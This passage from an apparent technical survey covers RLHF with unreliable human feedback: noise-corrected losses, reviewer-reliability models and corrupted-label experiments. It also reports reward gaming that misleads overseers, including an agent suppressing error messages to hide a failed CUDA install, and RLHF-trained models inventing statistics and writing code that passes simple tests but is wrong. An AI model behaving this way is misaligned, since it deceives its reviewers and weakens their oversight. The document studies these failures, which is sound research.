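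Let $G$ be the true value of what the AI did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the reviewer would give it after seeing the log. Standard RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, even with unlimited labels. Let $E^+$ be the amount by which the reviewer overestimates the value, and $E^-$ the amount by which they underestimate it, with each set to zero when it doesn't apply. Then

$$G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$$

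If the truly best policy and the policy that looks best to the reviewer are each not best by the other standard, moving from the first to the second raises the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the average of $G$. The average of $E^+ - E^-$ must therefore rise, so overestimation increases, underestimation decreases, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation, where the policy gains approval by making its work look better than it is. They call the second overjustification, where the policy sacrifices real value to make a better impression. At least one must occur, provided that the same events always produce the same log. Both definitions apply regardless of the AI's intentions.

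One of their examples shows when an agent benefits from hiding failures. The agent has to install the software CUDA. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. If an attempt fails with errors suppressed, the log contains nothing about CUDA, just as if the agent had skipped the installation. A reviewer who sees such a log assigns probability $h$ to the agent having hidden a failure.

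Suppose, for illustration, that skipping is worth 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. The reviewer values the silent log at $-6h$, so hiding a failure scores better than showing it whenever $h$ is below 5/6, or about 83%. In general, if a visible failure costs $F$ and hiding it costs a further $H$, hiding pays when

$$h < \frac{F}{F+H}$$

A very suspicious reviewer would remove this incentive, but would also penalise an agent that sensibly skipped the installation. With $h = 0.9$, the reviewer values skipping at −5.4, although its true value is 0. Lang and colleagues simulated a reviewer this suspicious and an installation that succeeded only 10% of the time. The trained policy attempted the installation even though skipping was the best choice.

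In another example, the agent installs the programming library NumPy. A successful installation normally leaves no message, which the reviewer prefers. The agent can also add a long record of its work, which proves success but annoys the reviewer. The best choice is to install quietly, but standard RLHF never settles on it. Skipping the installation always scores higher, because it produces the same silent log as a quiet success with no risk of an error message. The policy learns to skip the work if the reviewer trusts silent logs, and to produce the long record otherwise. In simulated training, the policy switched between these two behaviours almost exactly where the theory predicted, with four exceptions.

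A developer who knew what the reviewer believed on seeing each log could try to infer the true values from the labels, but sometimes the labels contain too little information. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The labels give only the average value of those two outcomes, weighted by the reviewer's beliefs, so a reward that strongly favours suppressing errors can fit the labels perfectly. In the NumPy example, the labels and beliefs together are enough to determine the true values.

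Lang and colleagues tested standard RLHF and a version that took the reviewer's beliefs into account in four simulated cases. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the other version found it in three cases, once by luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the reviewer's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values, as long as knowing the beliefs exactly would be enough to determine those values.

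*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general condition for inferring the true value of an AI's behaviour from a reviewer's feedback. The inference succeeds if the model of the reviewer's beliefs is complete, meaning that any two sets of values that would produce the same feedback also assign the same true value to the AI's behaviour. Such a model would be very difficult to write down for a large task, because real reviewers do not form a precise belief about everything a computer might have done.

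### Correcting the loss for random slips

Random slips are easier to correct, because a developer who knows how often they happen can remove their average effect. Suppose a pair contains answers A and B. Let $L_A$ be the ordinary training loss when the label favours A, and $L_B$ the loss when it favours B. Chowdhury and colleagues look for corrected losses, $\hat L_A$ and $\hat L_B$, whose average over possible slips equals the loss on the true label:

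$$(1-\varepsilon)\hat L_A + \varepsilon \hat L_B = L_A, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\hat L_B + \varepsilon \hat L_A = L_B$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat L_B$ and gives

$$\hat L_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_A - \varepsilon\,L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The corrected loss is therefore $(1-\varepsilon)$ times the loss on the given label, minus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on the reversed label, all divided by $1-2\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues developed it for DPO, but it also works for training a reward model.

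In the earlier example about the South African president, the loss was 0.13 for a label favouring Ramaphosa and 2.13 for a mistaken label favouring Zuma. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. If Ramaphosa is the true choice, the first occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%, so the average loss is 0.13, the same as with a clean label.

The average is right, but individual losses vary more. If the scores differ by $z$, the two corrected losses are $z/(1-2\varepsilon)$ apart, and their variance is

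$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,z^2}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

For a gap of two points, the variance is 1.8 when slips reverse 20% of labels and 24 when they reverse 40%. It grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, where the labels become random. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that leaving out the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance bounded without changing which policy minimises the loss. The useful signal shrinks by the same factor, so the labels are no more informative.

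The correction also requires a good estimate of $\varepsilon$. Suppose the developer assumes that slips reverse 20% of labels when they really reverse 10%. A true gap of 1.5 then becomes a learned gap of about 2.5. For a true gap of 3, the better answer wins 86% of the time, above the 80% maximum possible if slips reversed 20% of labels. The corrected loss then keeps falling as the learned gap grows towards infinity.

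We can't determine $\varepsilon$ from the labels on one pair. If an answer wins 69% of the time, the true gap could be 1.5 with 20% slips, or 0.80 with none. Several overlapping pairs can help, because true gaps add up and slips distort that sum. If A beats B by 1.5 and B beats C by 1.5, then A beats C by 3, but with 20% slips the gaps estimated from the labels are 0.80, 0.80 and 1.22. This works only if the Bradley-Terry model is accurate. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that $\varepsilon$ is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on data kept out of training.

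An older alternative, called the conservative loss, adds $\varepsilon$ times the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages overconfidence but shrinks the learned gaps a second time. In the example with a true gap of 1.5 and 20% slips, the learned gap falls from 0.80 to about 0.47. The conservative loss may still help when a model would otherwise memorise individual mistakes, which these long-run averages don't capture.

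The noise-corrected loss can do harm when reviewer errors are systematic. In the illustration where only 20% of reviewers spot the flaw, reviewers prefer the correct answer 44% of the time. Correcting for 20% random slips lowers this to 40%, so the reward model favours the flawed answer more strongly than it would without the correction.

### Modelling who is reliable

The corrected loss uses one error rate for everyone, but a model can also estimate each reviewer's reliability along with the scores. Crowd-BT, a model from 2013, gives each reviewer their own error rate. Another type of model multiplies the score gap by the reliability number that Liu and colleagues describe. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let this number range from 1 for an ideal reviewer to −1 for someone who consistently prefers the worse answer.

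The method needs no reference answers. It starts with provisional scores for the answers and checks whether each reviewer tends to choose the higher-scoring ones. It assigns high reliability to reviewers who do and near-zero reliability to those whose choices show no pattern. It then recalculates the scores, giving more weight to reliable reviewers, and repeats both steps until the scores and reliabilities barely change.

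*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model of each reviewer, based on a statistical method from 1979. For each possible true preference, including a tie, it estimates how often the reviewer gives each possible label. This can identify a reviewer who calls too many comparisons a tie, and it can overrule a majority. Suppose three reviewers who are each right 60% of the time prefer A, and two who are each right 90% of the time prefer B. If their errors are independent and A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds are 24 to 1 that B is better.

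These methods depend on reviewers judging overlapping material. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) study the model that multiplies the score gap by reliability. They prove that the labels determine the scores and reliabilities, up to a shift and a change of scale, under two conditions. The comparisons must link all the outputs, directly or through other outputs. The reviewers, except those who choose at random, must also be linked through shared pairs whose scores differ. Developers can fix the shift and scale by convention, for example by setting the average score to zero and the highest reliability to one.

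Reversing the sign of every score and every reliability leaves the probability of every label unchanged, and no convention can settle this ambiguity. The labels fit good reviewers and correct scores just as well as they fit reversed scores and perverse reviewers, who consistently prefer the worse answer. To choose between these, Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable reviewers outnumber perverse ones. They simulated every possible mix of reliable, random and perverse reviewers in a group of ten. The method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable reviewers outnumbered perverse ones, but learned the reverse when perverse reviewers were more numerous.

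Few real reviewers are perverse in general, but an honest reviewer who misses a persuasive flaw in one of two responses will choose the same response as a perverse reviewer. If most reviewers miss the flaw, a method that estimates reliability from agreement between reviewers will rate them as reliable and give less weight to the few who noticed it.

Some models represent reviewer bias explicitly. Shejole and colleagues discuss one from 2024 that adds a bonus to each answer in a certain group, with a different bonus for each reviewer. If the group is long answers, the model can estimate how much more one reviewer favors length than another. But if every reviewer overvalues long answers by one point, the labels are the same as if long answers were one point better and nobody was biased. Without outside information, the model can estimate only the differences in bias between reviewers, and the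 bias they share becomes part of the learned reward.

That information could be about what reviewers know. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely a reviewer's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given gaps in their knowledge. In a test where reviewers were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

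The flawed answer from the earlier illustration shows how such a method could succeed where voting fails. Suppose 10% of one group of reviewers and 20% of a better-informed group spot the flaw. The correct answer wins 37% of comparisons in the first group and 44% in the second, so the majority in each group prefers the flawed answer. But support for the correct answer rises with the share of reviewers who spot the flaw, and a straight line through the two results reaches 100% when everyone spots it. To draw that line, the developer has to know how often each group spots such flaws, which probably means testing both groups on similar problems that already have a reference answer.

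## Training experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Researchers can measure the effect of bad labels by adding errors on purpose. They reverse the labels on a share of the pairs in a preference dataset, train a model on the result and compare it with a model trained on the original labels. They know exactly which labels they reversed, whereas the errors in an ordinary dataset are not marked. Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the examples, so careful researchers repeat each run several times before attributing a difference to the labels.

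### Reversing labels in HH-RLHF

Wu, who found that annotators rarely notice a swapped choice, also tested how reversed labels affect a reward model. Wu made five versions of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random. On each version, Wu trained DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), five times and Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion, three times. Wu then tested every trained model on 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels.

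One measure was accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the annotator chose. The other was the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one.

The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to about the level of guessing. The margin shrank much faster. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it in the larger one.

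The smaller model's results are close to what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, since random errors shrink the gaps between scores without changing their order. Under the formula, reversing about 15% of labels halves a gap of three points, and reversing 25% halves even a very small gap. The larger model tolerated more corruption than the formula predicts, possibly because it saw each training pair only once. The fitted curve may also be inaccurate between 30% and 50% corruption, where Wu trained no models. Wu suggests that the much larger reward models in commercial use may tolerate more corruption, but two models of different designs are not enough to establish a trend.

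A halved margin need not do much harm, because a developer can compensate if the gaps all shrink evenly. The changes in which answers the model preferred are more worrying. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed with the model trained on clean labels on 11% of test pairs. Accuracy hardly changed, because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs, even with clean labels.

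Reversing labels also strengthened the smaller model's tendency to score longer answers higher. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

Statistical tests can detect the corruption. When Wu compared single models with a clean one, the test detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time. But such tests require several training runs or a reference model known to be clean, and developers seldom have either, so very large errors can go unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

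### Errors on close pairs

Real reviewers probably make most of their mistakes on close comparisons, so Wu also reversed 30% of the labels in two targeted ways. One version reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest margins, where one answer is clearly better, and the other reversed those with the smallest margins. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. The smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when Wu reversed half of all labels at random. Reversing the clear pairs changed that model's preference on 23% of test pairs and left the signal largely intact.

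This is surprising, because the Bradley-Terry formula suggests the opposite. During training, each label pushes the two scores apart with a strength of one minus the probability that the model gave that label. If the model already scores the better answer two points higher, a correct label has a strength of 0.12, while a reversed label pushes the wrong way with a strength of 0.88. If the scores are equal, either label has a strength of 0.5. Reversed labels should therefore do the most harm on clear pairs.

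Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. That is plausible for correct labels, but it doesn't explain why reversing the labels on clear pairs had so little effect. Both reward models showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but someone should repeat the test on another dataset before developers rely on the result.

The test was also harsher than ordinary carelessness would be. Wu reversed every label among the closest 30% of pairs, which teaches the model the wrong preference. Reviewers who guessed on those pairs would reverse only about half of them, so their labels would carry no information.

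### Choosing the best of many answers

Wu tested how faulty reward models affect a language model's answers by using best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. This method is a substitute for full RLHF that requires less computation. The language model Gemma-3n-E4B wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model then picked answers from sets of 1 to 64, and a reward model trained on the original labels graded the picks.

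Selection with the clean reward model raised the average grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as label corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. But even at 50%, the scores the corrupted reward models gave their selections kept rising as N grew.

The results at 50% corruption were inevitable. A reward model trained on uninformative labels can only choose at random with respect to quality, and the highest of 64 scores will usually exceed the highest of eight even if every score is a random number. A developer who watches only the reward model's own scores will therefore see improvement whether or not the answers get better. The gradual loss at lower levels of corruption is more informative, although the comparison still somewhat favours clean labels because the model that graded the answers was trained on them.

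Best-of-N selection also leaves the language model unchanged, so it cannot show what happens when a policy trains against a faulty reward for thousands of steps and learns new ways to score well.

### Why other results look reassuring

Wu cites a 2024 study in which reward models appeared robust until researchers reversed 30–40% of the labels. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues also report strong robustness in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). They trained reward models on HelpSteer2, where people grade each comparison on a seven-point scale from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). Their method learns how large a score gap corresponds to each grade. To simulate inattentive reviewers, they replaced some labels with random grades.

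A random grade does less damage than a reversed label because it often still favours the right answer. If the original label favoured answer A, three of the seven grades still favour A, three favour B and one is a tie. Replacing 25% of the labels with random grades therefore reverses only about 11% of preferences and turns another 4% into ties. If a tie counts as half a reversal, this is equivalent to reversing 12.5% of the labels. The table gives this equivalent for each level of corruption, along with the accuracy on two public tests of reward models.

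| Labels replaced | Equivalent share reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

After this conversion, the results do not conflict with Wu's. Both studies found that accuracy falls slowly when errors are random, and Afsharrad and colleagues did not report how much the reward margin shrank. Their model with 25% of labels replaced matched the clean one on RM-Bench, but its accuracy on RewardBench was 3.9 points lower overall and 8.2 points lower on reasoning questions. They still describe the two models as matching, and part of the gap could be chance, because in another test RewardBench accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear relation to the amount of noise.

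In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one grade up or down. Accuracy was 84.6% even when they moved every label. They call this systematic noise, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, so the errors tend to cancel. Moving a label one grade can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

Accuracy can also fail to reflect damage to a trained policy's answers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which a 10% increase in reversed labels could lower a model's win rate by 30%. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's.

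Xu and colleagues' own experiments show a similar gap between accuracy and win rate. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO on the HH_Golden dataset, reversing labels according to an invented rule. With 10% of the labels reversed, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but the win rate against the model before preference training fell from 87% to 34%, meaning a judge usually preferred the earlier model's answers. The same test on UltraFeedback lowered the win rate only from 67% to 60%. Xu and colleagues attribute the greater damage on HH_Golden to the clear difference in distribution between its chosen and rejected answers, which makes it easier for a model to overfit to the wrong ones.

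### Wrong answers on automatically checked tasks

Some of the clearest evidence that bad labels do harm comes from training with automatically checkable rewards. Earlier researchers had reported that such training in mathematics worked nearly as well when every reference answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of those supposedly wrong answers by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised a correct answer written in a different format.

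Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 models and further manual checks to remove 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training on only wrong answers gave results 8.5–10% lower on three sets of mathematics tests than training on correct ones. This did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm, and results fell by 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong.

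The model itself produced the wrong answers before training, so they were mistakes it already tended to make. When trained on them, it earned 149% more reward than another copy trained on the correct answers, but it learned less mathematics. A developer who judged the two runs by reward would have thought this one was going better.

Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms that might be less affected by errors, using data in which half the answers were wrong. All five finished 3.1–7.3% below ordinary training on clean data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training on the same faulty data. One corrects the reward using the error rate, and it failed even when given the true rate.

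Zhu and Kang then tested the effect of errors that people had really made. They used BIRD, a dataset of questions in plain English, each with a database query that should answer it. They reviewed 600 examples and corrected 372, with one author proposing each correction and a second checking it. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7–12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected versions.

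These results apply only indirectly to human preferences. When a reference answer is wrong, training rewards one particular mistake and no correct solution each time the problem comes up. A reward model combines many preference labels, so correct labels on similar pairs can outweigh a wrong one. A 10% error rate in one setting is therefore not equivalent to a 10% error rate in the other. Mathematics and database queries also have verifiable answers, and Zhu and Kang leave open whether open-ended tasks are as sensitive to errors.

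The BIRD experiment still matters to the study of human review because the errors were real and the researchers could correct them. It shows that ordinary human mistakes can substantially harm even large models.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

The corrected loss derived in the previous section assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues propose a method called FA-DPO that estimates a separate probability of error for each pair. It can use the length of the answers, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the current model scores them. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference and $\varepsilon$ is the estimated chance that this label is wrong, the training loss is

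$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is near zero, this is the ordinary loss. At one half, the label has no effect, and above one half, the method trains the model to prefer the answer the label marks as worse. Training alternates between improving the error estimates and improving the language model.

The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, using test labels that Xu and colleagues had not reversed.

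| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Conservative loss | Noise-corrected loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

The noise-corrected loss helped at 20% corruption but did worse than ordinary DPO at 40%, which fits the earlier calculation that correcting for random errors can amplify systematic ones. FA-DPO lost almost no performance, and it also did best with two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

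However, the test suits FA-DPO unusually well, because Xu and colleagues generated the errors with a formula based on the same kinds of features that the method examines. They reversed every label for which the formula exceeded a threshold. They made the task somewhat harder by letting FA-DPO use only the length of the answers, but the rule it had to find was still fairly simple. Real reviewers may make errors for reasons that have little to do with length, such as not knowing the subject. On the original UltraFeedback labels, FA-DPO's accuracy was 2.3 points higher than that of the best alternative, but its win rate was about the same as that of ordinary DPO (66.9% against 67.0%).

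### Using a small set of trusted labels

If the developer has some trusted labels, they can help estimate the pattern of errors in the noisy data. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ratings of single answers, reduced to good or bad. It set aside 5% of the data as trusted and flipped some of the labels in the rest, with a probability that depended on another reward model's prediction for each answer.

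For each answer, CleanRM estimates the probability that it would be labeled bad if it were good, and the probability that it would be labeled good if it were bad. It uses these to estimate the probable true label. It then compares the recovered labels with the trusted labels on similar answers and adjusts the probabilities until the two sets match as closely as possible. Finally, it trains a reward model with a version of the noise-corrected loss that uses each answer's own probabilities.

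The next table compares the methods by R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that a model predicts. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Same error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
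| Best method without trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Best rival with trusted labels | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Most of the gain over using a single error rate comes from estimating the error rate separately for each answer. Trusted labels seem to matter less, because the best competing method that used them barely outperformed the best method without them. On UltraFeedback, more trusted labels improved CleanRM little once it had about 60% of the trusted set, or roughly 3% of the data. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the trusted 5%. That could be a strong baseline, because all the methods in the table started from an existing reward model that had already learned a good deal about preferences.

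The gains carried over to policies. Pan and colleagues used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train Qwen3-8B, then measured its safety on HarmBench. The safety score was 0.67 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM. This is better evidence of practical value than reward model accuracy, although the label errors were again artificial.

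### Weighting reviewers by reliability

Huang and colleagues tested their reliability estimates on datasets in which several people had judged the same pair, instead of introducing artificial errors. During training, their method gives more weight to pairs on which reliable reviewers agree.

The method was tested on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, using three training algorithms and two language models. Most improvements were modest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, a variant of DPO that performed badly on some of the data without the method.

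Part of the benefit probably comes from leaving out ambiguous pairs. A simple majority vote produced ties on 12% of the MultiPref pairs, while Huang and colleagues' method classified 29% as ties and removed them from training. When they instead removed the pairs on which annotators had reported the least confidence, the Llama model's Arena-Hard win rate rose to 45.2%, about half of the full improvement, so a developer could get that much by asking annotators how sure they are.

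The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as one person. The method still improved most scores, but these results can't show that it identified reliable people.

### Where careful review helps most

Wu's targeted test suggests that developers who can afford only a little expert review should start with the closest pairs, since reversing those did the most damage. But the results on MultiPref suggest that leaving such pairs out is a cheaper option. Paying experts to judge them again is worthwhile only if the experts can agree, and the three psychiatrists who rated mental-health answers often could not.

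If experts check other reviewers' judgments on only the hardest pairs, the error rate they find will be higher than the rate in the rest of the dataset. A random sample avoids this problem but uses much of the experts' time on pairs that anyone could judge. A developer may therefore need one sample for measuring errors and another for correcting them.

The BIRD experiment gives the most direct evidence that a small amount of careful work can help, because correcting only 372 examples made a large difference. However, Zhu and Kang compared the corrected examples with the same number of uncorrected ones. Developers usually have to choose between a small corrected set and a larger uncorrected one at the same cost, and the experiment did not test whether several thousand uncorrected examples would have worked as well.

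### What artificial errors leave out

Most of these experiments added random errors or errors that followed a simple rule. Few imitated a reviewer who misses a subtle mistake because the answer is confident and well written, and robustness to random errors is weak evidence of robustness to that kind of error. The methods that estimate errors from a pattern may also fail if real reviewers' mistakes follow a more complicated pattern than the one the researchers invented.

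The "clean" labels are also a problem, because they are fallible judgments too. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already wrong, reversing a random 10% of all labels would make 7.5% of the labels wrong and correct another 2.5%. The error rate would rise by only five points, to 30%.

Wrong test labels also make the damage look smaller. On a test with 25% wrong labels, a model that always preferred the better answer would score 75%, and one that guessed would score 50%. The range between guessing and perfection is half what it would be with correct labels, so the 0.9-point fall that Wu measured could correspond to a real fall of 1.8 points. This assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to those in the test labels. If the original annotators shared a bias toward long or confident answers, both the clean and the corrupted models will have learned it, and the mistakes it causes will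 be scored as correct.

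## What models learn when trained on fallible approval

People can read carefully and still believe a wrong answer, a kind of mistake that reversing labels doesn't imitate. To study it, Wen and colleagues trained models on measures of human approval and then asked people to judge the results. This early work, from 2024, used small models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama-2-7B for reading comprehension and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

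### More approval, little more correctness

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most earlier readers. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Both models first learned from good examples, and Wen and colleagues then trained them with PPO.

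They used three rewards. For reading, they used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts, and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions. For programming, they used the simulated reward based on the two simplest tests.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. Ten students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Wen and colleagues had already dropped ten reading reviewers and ten programmers who did badly or cheated in a training phase, and they paid reviewers more for correct verdicts. Reviewers did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

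The table shows how their judgments changed. Correctness hardly improved with any of the three rewards.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Reviewers' error rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

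With the task-specific reward, reviewers made more errors than they would have by guessing at random. The false approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so each comparison is between two wrong outputs for the same question. Reviewers on the reading task were also completely confident in wrong answers more often after RLHF.

### What made the wrong outputs convincing

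The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the later inventions looked more convincing. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to the answer. Afterwards, on a question about funding open-access journals, the model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the reviewer cited as a reason to agree. The model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments became more consistent, too. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which reviewers easily noticed.

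In programming, RLHF led the model to write incorrect programs that passed all three to five of a reviewer's tests, while its incorrect programs before RLHF typically failed the first test. In one case, the program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the one from after passed only 26.8%, yet the reviewer recognized that the first was wrong and approved the second. Training did not use the reviewers' tests, so the model had learned to pass simple tests in general.

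The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled control flow. Reviewers who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, which the model had learned to pass. The model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

None of this requires an intention to mislead. PPO reinforced whatever scored well, and convincing errors scored well.

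### Ruling out lazy reviewers

Wen and colleagues found no sign that reviewers put less effort into judging the later outputs, a difference that could have made the results misleading. Reviewers on the reading task used their full three minutes for both models. Reviewers on the programming task spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

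A few gullible reviewers don't explain the results either, since the error rate rose for 71% of reviewers with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. The evidence is weakest for programming, where there were only ten reviewers and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

To test whether the faulty reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards only for correct reading answers and programs that passed every test. Reviewers then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than with the approval-based rewards.

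In programming, reviewers' confidence also became a better predictor of whether a program worked. The low false approval rate in reading is harder to interpret because it partly reflects poor writing. Training on correctness did not reward good arguments, so the model's arguments were unconvincing and reviewers often answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval. Unconvincing arguments would also lead reviewers to reject correct answers.

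Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong outputs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3% (guessing would score 50%) on a model that researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. Their probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. Catching deliberately planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch faults that training produces by accident.

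### Whether the training was realistic

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), that the pipeline was far from standard. In the reading task, neither reward model received the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The policy received only the opening of the passage, cut to about a tenth of the average passage length. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question.

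With so little information, the policy had few ways to improve besides becoming more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed the problems in the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the reward model and the policy the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but again hid the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompts.

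The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people found those wrong answers more convincing than before. They also did not test the task-specific reward, citing a limited computing budget.

Wen and colleagues say they limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers can't check a long document for every answer. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the reward model's information, since the reward model stands in for such a reviewer. It is a weaker defence of cutting the policy's text, since a developer would normally let a model read the document it has to answer questions about. The paper didn't mention either restriction, so its readers could not take them into account.

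The criticism has less force for programming, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. About a third were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. The reward is a larger concern, because a developer who had 34 tests per problem would not train on the easiest two. But Wen and colleagues chose this reward to imitate hurried people, and it tracked their reviewers' verdicts better than true correctness did.

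The experiment is good evidence that ordinary PPO can produce outputs that mislead people when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from convincing ones. The comparison with true correctness supports a causal link, at least in programming. The experiment doesn't show how often RLHF has this effect when both the policy and the reviewers have the information they need, or what happens with larger models, which make fewer errors but may produce more convincing arguments for the remaining ones. Wen and colleagues did not test longer time limits or more expert reviewers, either of which would probably have lowered the false approval rate.

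### Whether reviewers reward agreement

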